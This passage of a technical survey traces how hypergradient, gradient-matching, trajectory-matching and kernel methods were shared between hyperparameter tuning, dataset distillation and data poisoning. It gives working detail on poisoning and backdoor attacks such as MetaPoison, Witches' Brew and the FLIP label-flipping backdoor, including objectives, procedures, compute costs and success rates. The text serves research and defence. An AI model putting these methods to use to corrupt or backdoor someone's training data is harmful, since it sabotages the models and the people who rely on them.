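One of their examples shows how much the best attack depends on the measure of effort, $E$. It uses the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data falls by about 0.1 days a year, a warming trend that the fictional attacker wants to hide. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack adjusts nearly every year a little. It adds days after 1950 and subtracts them before, and the change grows by 0.1 days with each year of distance from 1950, to a maximum of about 5 days. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, by roughly 170 days. Both attacks flatten the line, but the first would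 be hard for an analyst to spot, while the second would be obvious.

They also made a spam filter ignore the word "credit", with an effort of 232 on their scale. Setting the word's frequency to zero in every email would have taken an effort of 390.

Researchers in data poisoning and hyperparameter optimization probably developed hypergradient methods independently, though a reference list can't prove it. Mei and Zhu cite the 2012 attack but no work on hyperparameters. They take the method from a 2007 survey of bilevel optimization and the problem from machine teaching, the study of which lesson would lead a student to a chosen conclusion. Their attacker is the teacher and the learning algorithm is the student. The implicit function theorem is also standard calculus, so neither group needed to learn it from the other.

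### From image denoising to hyperparameters

The history of unrolling is easier to trace. In *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling*, Domke (2012) studied energy models, which clean up or label an image $x$ by searching for the output $y$ with the lowest energy $E(y, x; w)$. Here the inner problem is the search for $y$, and the outer problem is ordinary training of the model weights $w$.

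Researchers usually trained such models by implicit differentiation. Domke's version solved the linear system with conjugate gradients, much as Do, Foo and Ng had done for hyperparameters in 2007, so a technique had already moved from hyperparameter tuning to image processing. If the search or the linear solver stopped too early, the gradient could be badly wrong. On one small denoising problem, Domke had to try tolerances from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$ to find the loosest one that worked.

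Domke instead stopped the search after a fixed number of steps, defined the loss on the result, and backpropagated through those steps. With 15 steps, the two better optimizers matched the test error of implicit differentiation, about 13%, and the faster of them needed far fewer gradient evaluations. On a larger scene-labelling task, implicit differentiation completed only a few weight updates in the several days of computing allowed.

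Maclaurin and colleagues name Domke's paper as the closest to their own. Domke kept every intermediate state in memory, which was reasonable for 15 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues contributed a way to recover the states by reversing training exactly, which let them differentiate through a whole training run with respect to any of its inputs.

That included the training data. In a short proof of concept, they started with ten blank images, gave them the fixed labels 0 to 9, and adjusted every pixel to improve performance on 10,000 validation examples from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They published the ten images but no accuracy figure for them. Some of the optimized pixel values are negative, which no real image file could contain. They also noted that the same chain of derivatives gives gradients for weighting or augmenting the data.

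By 2015, one paper contained rough versions of three of the four tasks. It did not discuss poisoning or cite any work on it. Changing the sign of the outer objective would have turned its ten learned digits into an availability attack, though one that requires the attacker to control the entire training set.

### Back-gradients as an attack

Muñoz-González and colleagues made that change two years later. They write in their abstract that they use back-gradient optimization, and in the introduction that other researchers first proposed it for hyperparameters. The borrowing is therefore documented, but their account of the earlier work is slightly inaccurate. They describe both Domke and Maclaurin's group as running training backwards to recover the parameters, but only Maclaurin's group did so.

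They borrowed back-gradients because implicit differentiation required training the model again to high accuracy after every adjustment to a poison. Back-gradients are exact for a truncated training run, so the attacker needed only 60 to 200 steps. To make a poison for a spam filter, they copied a training email and flipped the copy's label. They kept the new label fixed while they moved the copy's features in the direction that raised the loss on validation data, and they optimized one poison at a time.

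| Task | Model | Share of poisons | Effect on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | Two linear classifiers | 15% | Rises to as much as 30% |
| Spam detection | Network with 10 hidden neurons | 15% | Rises to as much as 25% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | Logistic regression | Under 6% | Almost doubles |
| MNIST, 8s read as 3s | Logistic regression | Under 4% | From about 20% to 50% on the 8s |
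| MNIST, digits 1, 5 and 6 | Logistic regression | Under 1% | From 2% to 4.3% |
| MNIST, digits 1, 5 and 6 | Convolutional network | Under 1% | No significant change |

The experiments were small, with each spam filter trained on 100 emails, so a 15% share of poisons was fewer than 20. The attacker also knew the exact training set. Still, the poisons did more damage than mislabelling alone. On the three-digit task, randomly flipping labels raised the error of logistic regression only from 2% to 2.1%.

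Muñoz-González and colleagues (last row) adopted back-gradients to poison deep networks, which implicit differentiation could not handle in practice. They computed ten poisons through every layer of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, which they believed nobody had done before, but the poisons barely affected the network. The small number of poisons explains only part of this, since ten poisons more than doubled the error of logistic regression in the same setting. The large effects all came from linear models and one tiny network. They concede that deep networks may be more resilient, and leave a proper evaluation to later work.

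They also tested whether poisons crafted for one learning algorithm work against another, which they say nobody had done before. On spam and ransomware-detection datasets, poisons made for one linear classifier worked about equally well on the other and had a weaker but noticeable effect on the small network. Poisons made for the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. On digits, poisons made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and poisons made for the convolutional network did no better against logistic regression than random label flips. The spam and ransomware tests favoured the attacker, who lacked only the victim's learning algorithm and still had all of the victim's data.

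### Distillation, with an attack in the same paper

Wang, Torralba and colleagues named the field of dataset distillation in *Dataset Distillation* (2018). They were inspired mainly by network distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one), but they cite both Domke and Maclaurin's group for the gradient computation. They also acknowledge that Maclaurin's group had "slightly touched on" learning a training set.

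In the simplest version, a network with starting parameters $w_0$ takes a single step on the synthetic examples $z$:

$$w_1 = w_0 - \tilde{\eta}\,\nabla_w L(w_0, z)$$

The distiller then adjusts both $z$ and the learning rate $\tilde{\eta}$ to lower the loss of $w_1$ on the real data. This works well if $w_0$ is known in advance. Three training steps on ten synthetic images raised one network's MNIST accuracy from 13% to 94%, compared with 99% for full training. On CIFAR-10, 30 steps on 100 images gave 54%, compared with 80% for full training.

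Many of these images look like noise, because they encode that one starting point along with the data. Wang and colleagues use linear regression to show why images that work from every starting point are hard to make. Let $X$ be the matrix of $M$ synthetic inputs with $D$ features each, and $t$ their targets. With squared error, one step gives

$$w_1 = \Big(I - \frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M} X^\top X\Big) w_0 + \frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M} X^\top t$$

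$w_1$ is right for every $w_0$ only if the bracket is zero. That requires $X^\top X$ to have full rank, so there must be at least as many synthetic examples as features. A 28×28 image has 784 features, so ten images are far too few.

They settled for a weaker goal and optimized the images over many random network initializations drawn from the same distribution. The images then began to look like digits and ships, and accuracy fell. On networks not used in the distillation, 100 distilled images gave average accuracies of 79.5% on MNIST and 36.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.6% and 21.3% for 100 randomly chosen real images. A much older method, which clusters the real images and gives each test image the label of its nearest cluster centre, reached 92.2% on MNIST.

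"Dataset Distillation," by Wang and colleagues, also includes a poisoning attack. They optimized synthetic images so that a single gradient step on them should make a fully trained classifier misclassify one category as another while still getting the rest right. To do this, they changed the outer objective to match that goal and replaced the random starting parameters with those of trained classifiers. They optimized the images on 2,000 trained networks and tested them on 200 others. The baseline was real images with the wrong label. Some of these worked about as well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the distilled images worked significantly better than all of them.

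"Dataset Distillation" cites Biggio's and Muñoz-González's attacks and presents its own as a new form of poisoning, since the victim needs to train on the bad data only once. An intruder who hijacked a data feed for one step could use it, but would have to supply that step's whole batch, with no clean examples to dilute it. The method also optimizes the learning rate, which, taken literally, gives the attacker control over a setting that belongs to the victim. That is a natural assumption in distillation but a strong one in poisoning.

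### Hyperparameters by the million

Researchers continued to use implicit differentiation alongside unrolling. In a paper posted in 2019 and published in 2020, Lorraine and colleagues applied one implicit method to several of these problems, approximating the inverse Hessian with a truncated Neumann series. The link to Maclaurin and colleagues' 2015 paper was partly personal, since David Duvenaud co-authored both. Lorraine and colleagues credit dataset distillation to Maclaurin's and Wang's groups, and use it as a benchmark for hyperparameter optimization because each pixel is a hyperparameter and people can inspect the resulting images.

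They learned one image per class for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the last with 307,200 pixel values. The MNIST digits are recognizable, while the CIFAR images resemble average colours. They also trained a small network to distort training images in helpful ways, treating its 6,659 weights as hyperparameters. This raised the test accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 92.6% to 94.6%. Unrolling three steps gave 94.7%, so unrolling and the implicit method reached almost the same accuracy for equal numbers of steps or terms. The implicit method used less memory.

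Their language-model experiment suggests that tuning more hyperparameters does not always help much. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Tuning seven regularization settings lowered a small model's test perplexity from 71.9 to 66.4, and tuning 1.7 million lowered it to 66.1.

With so many hyperparameters, the validation set in effect becomes a second training set. In a test on MNIST, holding out the usual 10% of the data was enough to tune a single weight-decay setting. When every parameter had its own setting, the best results came from holding out a much larger share to fit the hyperparameters and then retraining the model on all the data. A poisoner can't use this approach because the victim controls the data split and the retraining.

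### MetaPoison

By 2020 most researchers studying poisoning attacks on deep networks had abandoned hypergradients. The dominant clean-label attack was feature collision, in which the attacker alters a training image until a network's internal representation of it matches that of the target image. This works if the victim fine-tunes a network the attacker knows. It fails if the victim trains from scratch, because the victim's network then represents images differently from the one the attacker used.

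Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the bilevel problem with a technique from meta-learning, where researchers look for starting parameters from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. To find them, they differentiate through just those few steps. Huang, Geiping and colleagues cite this work, along with hyperparameter search, architecture search and the 2017 attack, so the borrowing is again documented. (They too misdescribe a predecessor, listing Mei and Zhu's implicit method among those that unroll the whole of training.)

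They unrolled two steps. For each set of poisons, they kept 24 proxy models at different stages of training, from nearly untrained to well advanced, and repeated the following procedure 60 times:

1. Copy each model and train the copy for two steps on data that includes the poisons.
2. Measure how far each copy is from giving the target image the attacker's chosen label, and backpropagate that loss through the two steps to the poisons.
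3. Average over the 24 models, update the poisons, and pull them back within the permitted distance of the original images.
4. Train every model for one more ordinary epoch, and restart any that has finished from new random parameters.

The method used an ensemble because poisons made with a single proxy model overfitted to it. They steered that network at that stage of training but failed on a newly initialized one. Averaging over many training stages and initializations produces poisons that push any network slightly toward the attacker's goal whenever they appear in a batch, and these pushes add up over a full training run.

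MetaPoison gives three reasons why unrolling only two steps might suffice. First, Shaban and others proved that, under mild conditions, the error from truncation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Second, numerical errors accumulate over long unrolls. Third, an exact hypergradient for one training run would overfit to that run. The third reason is the most persuasive for a poisoner, who will never see the victim's run. Lorraine and colleagues, however, warn that short unrolls can bias the hypergradient.

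The results were much stronger than those of feature collision. When the victim fine-tuned a known network, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for a 100% success rate. The tests on victims that trained from scratch used ten target images for each pair of classes and six networks with different random seeds for each target. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the target the label the attacker wanted. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded, whatever share of the data was poisoned. Overall accuracy hardly changed until that share reached 10%.

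Victims often use a different architecture, so they crossed three of them, with the budget still at 1%:

| Poisons made on | Victim: small ConvNet | Victim: ResNet20 | Victim: VGG13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ConvNet | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

The choice of proxy model mattered more than whether its architecture matched the victim's. Poisons made on VGG13 were the weakest against every victim, including VGG13. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. Changing the victim's learning rate or batch size lowered that rate to no less than 83%, and randomly cropping and flipping the training images lowered it to 76%.

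They also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained image classifiers without revealing how. At a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of attacks succeeded, but they trained only 20 models for each budget, so this was a handful of successes. The result shows that the attack could work without knowing the victim's architecture or training settings, although the attacker still supplied the whole dataset and knew what the clean part contained.

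Crafting 500 poisons took about six hours on one GPU. Changing the attack only required a new outer objective. In one variant, the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, using only images from the target's own class, to stop the model from recognizing the target. This worked in all 20 trials with a bird as the target and in 19 of 20 with an aeroplane. Someone might use this approach to avoid later identification by a face-recognition system, by submitting altered photos to it.

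These results are compatible with the resilience of deep networks that Muñoz-González and colleagues reported. Their attack on the convolutional network tried to raise its average error, whereas MetaPoison usually had to change only the label the network assigned to one image. A network can misclassify one image without losing accuracy on others.

### What did not carry over

Poisoning researchers borrowed a way to estimate the hypergradient, but they had to replace much of the surrounding method because a poisoner, unlike someone tuning hyperparameters, does not control the real training run. Most of the changes that Huang, Geiping and colleagues made, including the 24 staggered models and the random restarts, address this lack of control.

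Dataset distillation has part of the same problem, because other people will train on the distilled images with unknown random seeds. Wang and colleagues had already dealt with this by sampling many initializations, and Maclaurin and colleagues had used fresh seeds when optimizing learning rates three years before that. Huang, Geiping and colleagues do not list distillation among the precursors of their unrolling. The fix may therefore be another parallel invention, although the idea is obvious enough that it hardly matters who had it first.

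Each task kept its own constraints. A distilled image can have negative pixel values and look like noise, as long as a network learns from it. MetaPoison's images had to pass for ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the paper limited each pixel to a shift of 8 on the 255-point scale, plus a slight change of colour. It took these limits from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that is already trained. Hyperparameter research had nothing comparable.

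Researchers in each field also kept their own standards of success. Those tuning hyperparameters report validation and test scores for models they train themselves. In dataset distillation, Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over 200 unseen networks, while Lorraine and colleagues, who used distillation as a benchmark, mostly judged the images by eye. Poisoning researchers count successful attacks over targets and seeds and, from 2017, test whether poisons transfer to other learners. An estimator that does well by the standards of hyperparameter tuning may therefore be untested for poisoning. For example, Lorraine and colleagues' implicit method matched unrolling on data augmentation, but they had no reason to check whether its output would still work with a different architecture, and their main text does not mention poisoning.

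## Matching gradients, trajectories and kernels instead of differentiating through training

Even two unrolled steps take a lot of computation when an attacker has to average them over 24 networks, as MetaPoison does. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one such attack takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 epochs (passes through the dataset) of ordinary training. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, it estimates over 500 GPU-days. All five people who wrote MetaPoison also worked on *Witches' Brew*, so they knew the method well.

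Dataset distillation had the same problem. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) point out in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching* that every change to the synthetic images requires retraining a network and backpropagating through the training steps. This rules out large networks and long training runs.

Distillers and poisoners both turned to optimizing an easier surrogate objective in place of the true outer objective $F$. Over the next few years, the two groups adopted several surrogates in closely related forms.

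### Gradient matching

Zhao and colleagues started by changing the goal. Instead of a low loss on the real data, they required that training on the synthetic set $S$ lead to the same parameters as training on the real set $T$. But the final parameters can be far from anything that a few steps on $S$ can reach, with poor local minima in between. They therefore required the two networks to stay together at every step. If both have the same parameters at step $t$ and use the same learning rate, they also have the same parameters at step $t+1$ whenever their gradients agree. The objective becomes

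$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{w_0} \sum_{t} D\big(\nabla_w L_S(w_t),\; \nabla_w L_T(w_t)\big)$$

where $D$ adds up one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, computed separately for the weights leading into each unit of the network. The algorithm starts with a random network and, for each class, adjusts the synthetic pixels so that their gradient matches the gradient of a batch of real images. It then trains the network briefly on the synthetic images and repeats. After a number of rounds it starts again with a new random network, so that the images do not depend on one initialization.

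Geiping and colleagues wanted a network to give a target image $x^t$ the wrong label $y^{adv}$. The obvious way is to put the mislabelled target into the training set, but a clean-label attacker can't do this. The attacker can, however, perturb correctly labelled images until their gradient points in the direction that the mislabelled target's gradient would have:

$$\min_\Delta \; 1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_w \ell(x^t, y^{adv}; w),\; \sum_i \nabla_w \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; w)\Big)$$

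Each perturbation $\Delta_i$ has to stay small, and $w$ is a single network already trained on clean data. So the poisoner matches a few perturbed images to one mislabelled image only at $w$, whereas the distiller matches synthetic images to the whole real dataset at many points in training.

The poisoner's objective is closely related to the hypergradient. Let $F$ be the loss on the mislabelled target and $g$ the gradient of the training loss on the poisons. After one small training step, $F(w - \eta g) \approx F(w) - \eta\, \nabla F^\top g$, so aligning $g$ with $\nabla F$ lowers $F$. Differentiating $-\nabla F^\top g$ with respect to the pixels gives $-\nabla F^\top M$, where $M$ contains the mixed derivatives that relate pixels to parameters. This is the implicit formula without the inverse Hessian. *Witches' Brew* thus roughly unrolls a single step, ignoring the lengths of the gradients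 and how later training would amplify or undo the step.

Matching gradients takes much less computing than differentiating through training. The attacker differentiates only through the poisons and can download a trained network instead of training one. Poisoning ImageNet took under four GPU-hours. Altering 0.05% of the images, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 on the 255-point scale, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against a randomly initialized ResNet-18, a common image classifier. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered and a pixel limit of 16, it succeeded 90% of the time against the same architecture, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison.

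Success depended on data augmentation and model architecture, which the formula leaves out. When the victim trained without augmentation (random crops and flips), the attack always worked on CIFAR-10. When the victim used it, success fell to 32.5%, but applying the same random changes while optimizing the poisons raised it to 91%. In a benchmark with a limit of 8, poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that architecture but only 8% against VGG11. Using a mixed ensemble of six proxy models raised success against VGG11 to 35%. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, with a looser limit of 32, the attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five in all of them.

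Zhao and colleagues compared their method with Wang and colleagues' unrolled distillation, using the same networks. With ten images per class, their method reached 93.9% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 79.5% for unrolled distillation, and 39.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 36.8%. It took half the time and, on CIFAR-10, used half the memory. On MNIST, its results also varied much less between runs. The surrogate beat a method designed to optimize the true objective, which suggests that short unrolled runs optimized that objective poorly.

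Neither paper cites the other, although they appeared three months apart and Zhao and colleagues revised theirs in 2021. Both may have drawn on research on gradient leakage, which they cite. That research showed that someone who sees the gradient of a private image can often reconstruct the image by searching for pixels that produce the same gradient. Geiping had co-written one of the gradient leakage papers. *Witches' Brew* notes that, with a single poison and no limit on the perturbation, its attack becomes this reconstruction, and the best poison is the target image itself.

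### Why small mismatches matter

The case for gradient matching is an argument by induction. Two networks start with the same parameters and take identical steps, so they end with the same parameters and the same value of $F$. This is valid, but it needs exact agreement at every point of the run. Suppose that the gradients differ by at most $\delta$, and that the real gradient changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance moved. Then the gap $e_t$ between the two networks satisfies

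$$e_{t+1} \le (1+\eta \ell)\, e_t + \eta \delta \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad e_T \le \frac{\delta}{\ell}\big((1+\eta \ell)^T - 1\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\ell = 1$, a hundred steps could, in the worst case, magnify the mismatch almost 14,000 times. Where the loss is a simple bowl, each step also shrinks the gap, and the errors stay bounded. The objective doesn't measure which of these cases applies.

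The one-parameter model shows the problem without any explosion. Its three data points and weight decay give the gradient $4w - 9$, and training ends at 2.25. One synthetic point $s$ of weight 1 gives the gradient $2w - s$. At the starting point $w = 0$ the two agree if $s = 9$, but they agree nowhere else, and full training on $s = 9$ ends at 4.5. The fit improves if $s$ has to bring the parameter to the right place after several steps of size 0.1:

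| Steps matched, starting from 0 | Synthetic point $s$ | Where full training on $s$ ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7.23 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 5.01 | 2.51 |
| The whole run | 4.5 | 2.25 |

If the synthetic point could have weight 3, placing it at 3 would match the real gradient for every $w$, and one step would be enough. In practice, a handful of images can't match the gradient of 50,000 images at every setting of a network's parameters.

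A targeted poisoner doesn't need the victim's network to follow a particular path, as long as the loss on the mislabelled target keeps falling. Geiping and colleagues prove that it falls at every step if the full training gradient stays within 90 degrees of the target's gradient and the steps are small enough. If the angle also stays below some fixed limit smaller than 90 degrees, training approaches a point where the target's gradient is zero. They call this lasting alignment their strongest assumption, because they optimize the alignment at only one network. It also has to hold for the whole training gradient, of which the poisons contribute perhaps 1%. When they measured the alignment while a victim trained, it stayed positive in the poisoned run and became negative in a clean one.

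### Trajectory matching

Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, suspected that distilled images were failing because of accumulated errors. Their remedy was to match many steps at once. They trained 200 networks on the real CIFAR data and saved the parameters after every epoch. They call these records expert trajectories. To distill, they copy an expert's parameters $w^*_t$ from a random point, train the copy for $N$ steps on the synthetic images to get $\hat{w}_{t+N}$, and compare it with the expert after $M$ steps on real data:

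$$\min_S \; \frac{\|\hat{w}_{t+N} - w^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|w^*_t - w^*_{t+M}\|^2}$$

Because $M$ is much larger than $N$, a few steps on synthetic data must have the same effect as many steps on real data. The denominator keeps the signal strong late in training, when the expert's parameters hardly change. The method backpropagates through the $N$ steps to the pixels and the synthetic learning rate. This is again truncated unrolling, but with a target from much later in training in place of $F$. The targets need to be computed only once, which takes eight GPU-hours, and storing them takes about 12 gigabytes.

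With ten images per class, a small convolutional network reached 65.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using trajectory matching, compared with 52.1% using DSA, an improved version of Dataset Condensation and the best gradient-matching method. Another experiment tested the suspicion directly, on CIFAR-100 with one image per class. It measured how close training on the distilled images could come to the result of training on real data for a varying number of steps from the same start. DSA's images failed to follow the real run over longer stretches, while those from trajectory matching did much better. Trajectory matching did poorly with $N = 1$ and a small $M$, and did best with both relatively large.

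Matching over a longer range does not always help, however. Methods that optimize through the entire training process cover the longest range but scored lower, which Cazenavette and colleagues attribute to instability or crude approximations. *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (2023) found that, as the number of synthetic images grows, matching late parts of the trajectory starts to help and matching early parts tends to do harm. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes two methods that change the expert trajectories themselves. One steers them through flatter regions of the loss, and the other replaces their zigzag paths with straight ones.

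Matching parameters also ties the images to the architecture that has those parameters. The paper reports little overfitting of this kind, but its results suggest more. Images that trained the original network to 64.3% accuracy trained a ResNet to 46.4% and AlexNet to 34.2%. On AlexNet, they no longer outperformed DSA's images.

### FLIP

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, adapted trajectory matching from dataset distillation to plant a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker might be a group of crowd workers paid to label someone else's photographs. Because the images are left unchanged, no training image contains the trigger pattern. Ideally, the attacker would maximize the attack's success rate on triggered images plus a multiple of the trained model's accuracy on clean ones, but optimizing this directly would require backpropagating through all of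 training.

Their attack, FLIP, starts with experts that learned the backdoor in the usual way, from images that carry the trigger and a false label. FLIP then looks for labels $\tilde{y}$ on the clean images that would move a network the way the poisoned images moved the expert. From the expert's parameters $w_k$, one step on the poisoned batch leads to $w_{k+1}$, and one step on the clean version with labels $\tilde{y}$ leads to $u_{k+1}$:

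$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \; \frac{\|w_{k+1} - u_{k+1}\|^2}{\|w_{k+1} - w_k\|^2}$$

Both steps start from the same point and use the same learning rate, so the numerator is $\eta^2$ times the squared difference between two gradients. FLIP is therefore gradient matching at points along an expert's path, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge. The optimized labels are probability distributions over the classes. A final step flips only the labels of the images where a wrong class exceeds the correct one by the largest margin.

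FLIP changed 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, or 2%. A ResNet-32 trained on the result classified 99.4% of trucks with a faint wave pattern as deer, and its accuracy on clean images fell by less than two points. Simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip, such as picking the images most similar to the trigger, needed about ten times as many changes. The same number of flips was less effective in other settings, with success rates of 48% on a VGG network and 21% for a trigger of three altered pixels. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the success rate levelled off at about 57%.

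The labels transferred surprisingly well. With 1,500 flips made for a ResNet-32, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on a ResNet-18, compared with 82% for flips made on a ResNet-18 itself. As with MetaPoison, using a good proxy mattered more than matching the victim's architecture. Knowing only part of the victim's training images weakened the attack more than not knowing the architecture or the random seed. The flips also varied. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) found that, in an attack with 1,500 flips, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer", so some of the backdoor comes from other kinds of label flips.

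Single-step matching works surprisingly well here, given how poorly it worked for distillation. Jha and colleagues recognize that a network trained on the new labels will drift away from the expert, and they expect the attack to weaken gradually if training is "not too chaotic". They found that experts trained for one epoch gave stronger attacks than experts trained for longer, because the mismatch grows with time. Part of the explanation may be that the attacker needs to imitate only a small part of what the expert learned. The network can learn the rest from the 98% of labels that remain correct, whereas in distillation it has to learn everything from the distilled images.

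FLIP uses a distillation method to poison an ordinary dataset, so its victim may know nothing about distillation. Other attacks plant a backdoor in a distilled dataset, and their victim is someone who downloads a small synthetic dataset to save compute. In Liu and others (2023), the attacker runs the distillation and works a trigger into the synthetic images. In *Dark Distillation* (2025), the attacker has no access to the original data and tampers with a distilled set that someone else made.

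### Replacing the network with a kernel

Another way to avoid the inner training run is to pick a model whose training has a closed-form solution. Very wide neural networks come close to this. As the layers widen, each parameter has to move less, and the network's output becomes almost linear in the parameters. What then matters is the neural tangent kernel, defined for a network $f$ as

$$K(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\nabla_w f(x)^\top \nabla_w f(x')\big]$$

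which measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. With squared error, the trained network's predictions follow from a matrix of these values.

Nguyen and others used this for distillation in a method called Kernel Inducing Points, or KIP. They replace the network with kernel ridge regression, which fits the synthetic images $S$ with a penalty $\lambda$, and minimize its error on the real data $T$:

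$$\min_{S} \; \big\| y_T - K_{TS}\,(K_{SS} + \lambda I)^{-1} y_S \big\|^2$$

Yuan and Wu's Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA) has the same structure with the opposite aim. As Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, describe it, the attacker adds faint perturbations $\delta$ to the training images $D$ in order to maximize the loss on validation images $V$. For a network trained with learning rate $\eta$ until time $t$, the kernel theory gives

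$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big( K_{VD}\, K_{DD}^{-1} (I - e^{-\eta K_{DD}\, t})\, y_D,\; y_V \big)$$

When $t$ is large, the exponential vanishes and the prediction is the distiller's formula with $\lambda = 0$. Unlike the matching methods, both keep the true form of the outer objective, the trained model's error on other data, and approximate the inner problem. Computing the hypergradient then requires only matrix algebra, with no training run to unroll.

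The kernel matrix is a bigger computational problem for a poisoner than for a distiller. A distiller with 100 synthetic images inverts a 100×100 matrix, while a poisoner who perturbs all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs one with 2.5 billion entries. But with the kernel, the attacker does not have to guess the width or random initial weights of the victim's network. Hapuarachchi and Xiong call NTGA the first clean-label attack to lower overall accuracy without knowledge of the victim's model.

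KIP optimizes its images for an infinitely wide network, and they give lower accuracy on real networks, which have finite width. In tests by Cazenavette and colleagues, a network trained on one KIP image per class reached 49.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,024 channels per layer, but only 38.3% with the usual 128. Trajectory matching reached 46.3% with 128 channels. The kernel also stays fixed during training, whereas an ordinary network learns new features.

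NTGA is no longer a strong way to protect data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that several other methods outperform it, including Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise. Adversarial training and simple image transformations make it less effective. The perturbed images are also linearly separable, meaning that a very simple classifier can sort them by class, which someone training on the data can use to detect the tampering.

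### Choosing the bad model first

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, split availability poisoning into two separate problems. They first find a bad model by changing the parameters directly, with no data involved. Then they search for poisons that would make training stop at that model. Call its parameters $\tilde{w}$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Training can rest at $\tilde{w}$ only if the average clean gradient and the average poison gradient cancel there, so the attack, called Gradient Cancelling, drives their sum towards zero:

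$$\min_{\text{poisons}} \; \big\| g_{\text{clean}}(\tilde{w}) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(\tilde{w}) \big\|^2$$

It refines an earlier attack by Koh and others based on the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. The attacker can compute this sum without training a model on the poisons, which removes the inner problem.

In the one-parameter model, suppose the attacker wants $\tilde{w} = 3$. The clean gradient at $\tilde{w}$ is $4 \times 3 - 9 = 3$, and a poison at $x$ contributes $3 - x$, so a poison at 6 cancels it. Training on 1, 2, 6 and 6 with the same weight decay gives $w = 15/5 = 3$.

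Bad models are easy to find. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, changing the parameters by half their overall size lowered accuracy from 99% to 73%. An earlier poisoning attack with $\varepsilon = 3\%$ moved the parameters further than that but left accuracy at 98%. It is harder to determine whether any training data can produce a given bad model, and Lu and colleagues answer this exactly for some simple learners.

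In least-squares regression, a poison can have as large a gradient as the attacker likes, so any budget above zero is enough. In logistic regression, however, the component of any single example's gradient in the direction of $\tilde{w}$ can't go below about $-0.28$. If the clean gradient has a component of 0.014 in that direction, the attacker needs $\varepsilon$ of at least $0.014/0.28$, or 5%. Below this threshold, no algorithm can produce the model. Both attackers and defenders can calculate the threshold before any poisons are made.

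Training could stop at a point where the gradients cancel, but it won't necessarily do so. The victim starts somewhere else and may settle in another minimum, or $\tilde{w}$ may be a saddle point that training moves away from. The definition excludes neither case, although Lu and colleagues mention that one could add conditions on curvature. Matching gradients along a path can let training drift away from the intended endpoint, while cancelling them at the endpoint does not ensure that training reaches it. Gradient Cancelling also did little damage in Engstrom and colleagues' comparison, where the poisons had to be valid images.

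### Back to the outcome

Even perfect matching is also limited, because it reproduces the errors of training on the real data. In the one-parameter model, the synthetic point that best reproduces the real run is 4.5, which trains the model to 2.25 when the correct value is 2. Optimizing the true outer objective instead leads to a synthetic point at 4, which trains the model to exactly 2. The trajectory-matching loss would be higher at 4 than at 4.5.

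Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching*, make a related complaint. Synthetic data can score well on a matching objective and still train a poor model, because agreement during training does not guarantee a good result at the end. They propose to match the outcome. Let $I_{-T}$ be the change in a network's final parameters from removing the real data, and $I_{+S}$ the change from adding the synthetic data. They minimize

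$$\min_S \; \| I_{-T} + I_{+S} \|$$

If the two changes cancel, swapping one dataset for the other leaves the final network unchanged. The method estimates both changes from checkpoints of a run on the real data and never trains on $S$ during distillation. This only partly returns to the original problem. $F$ does not appear in the objective, and the goal of equal final parameters is the one that Zhao and colleagues started from and gave up as too hard to reach.

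The methods in the table reach strong accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of small network, though they differ in how they prepare the images and whether they also learn the labels.

| Training data | 1 image per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4% | 26.0% | 43.4% |
| Gradient matching (Dataset Condensation) | 28.3% | 44.9% | 53.9% |
| Kernel (KIP) | 38.3% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
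| Trajectory matching | 46.3% | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| Influence Matching | 49.9% | 72.5% | 78.1% |

All 50,000 real images give 84.8%.

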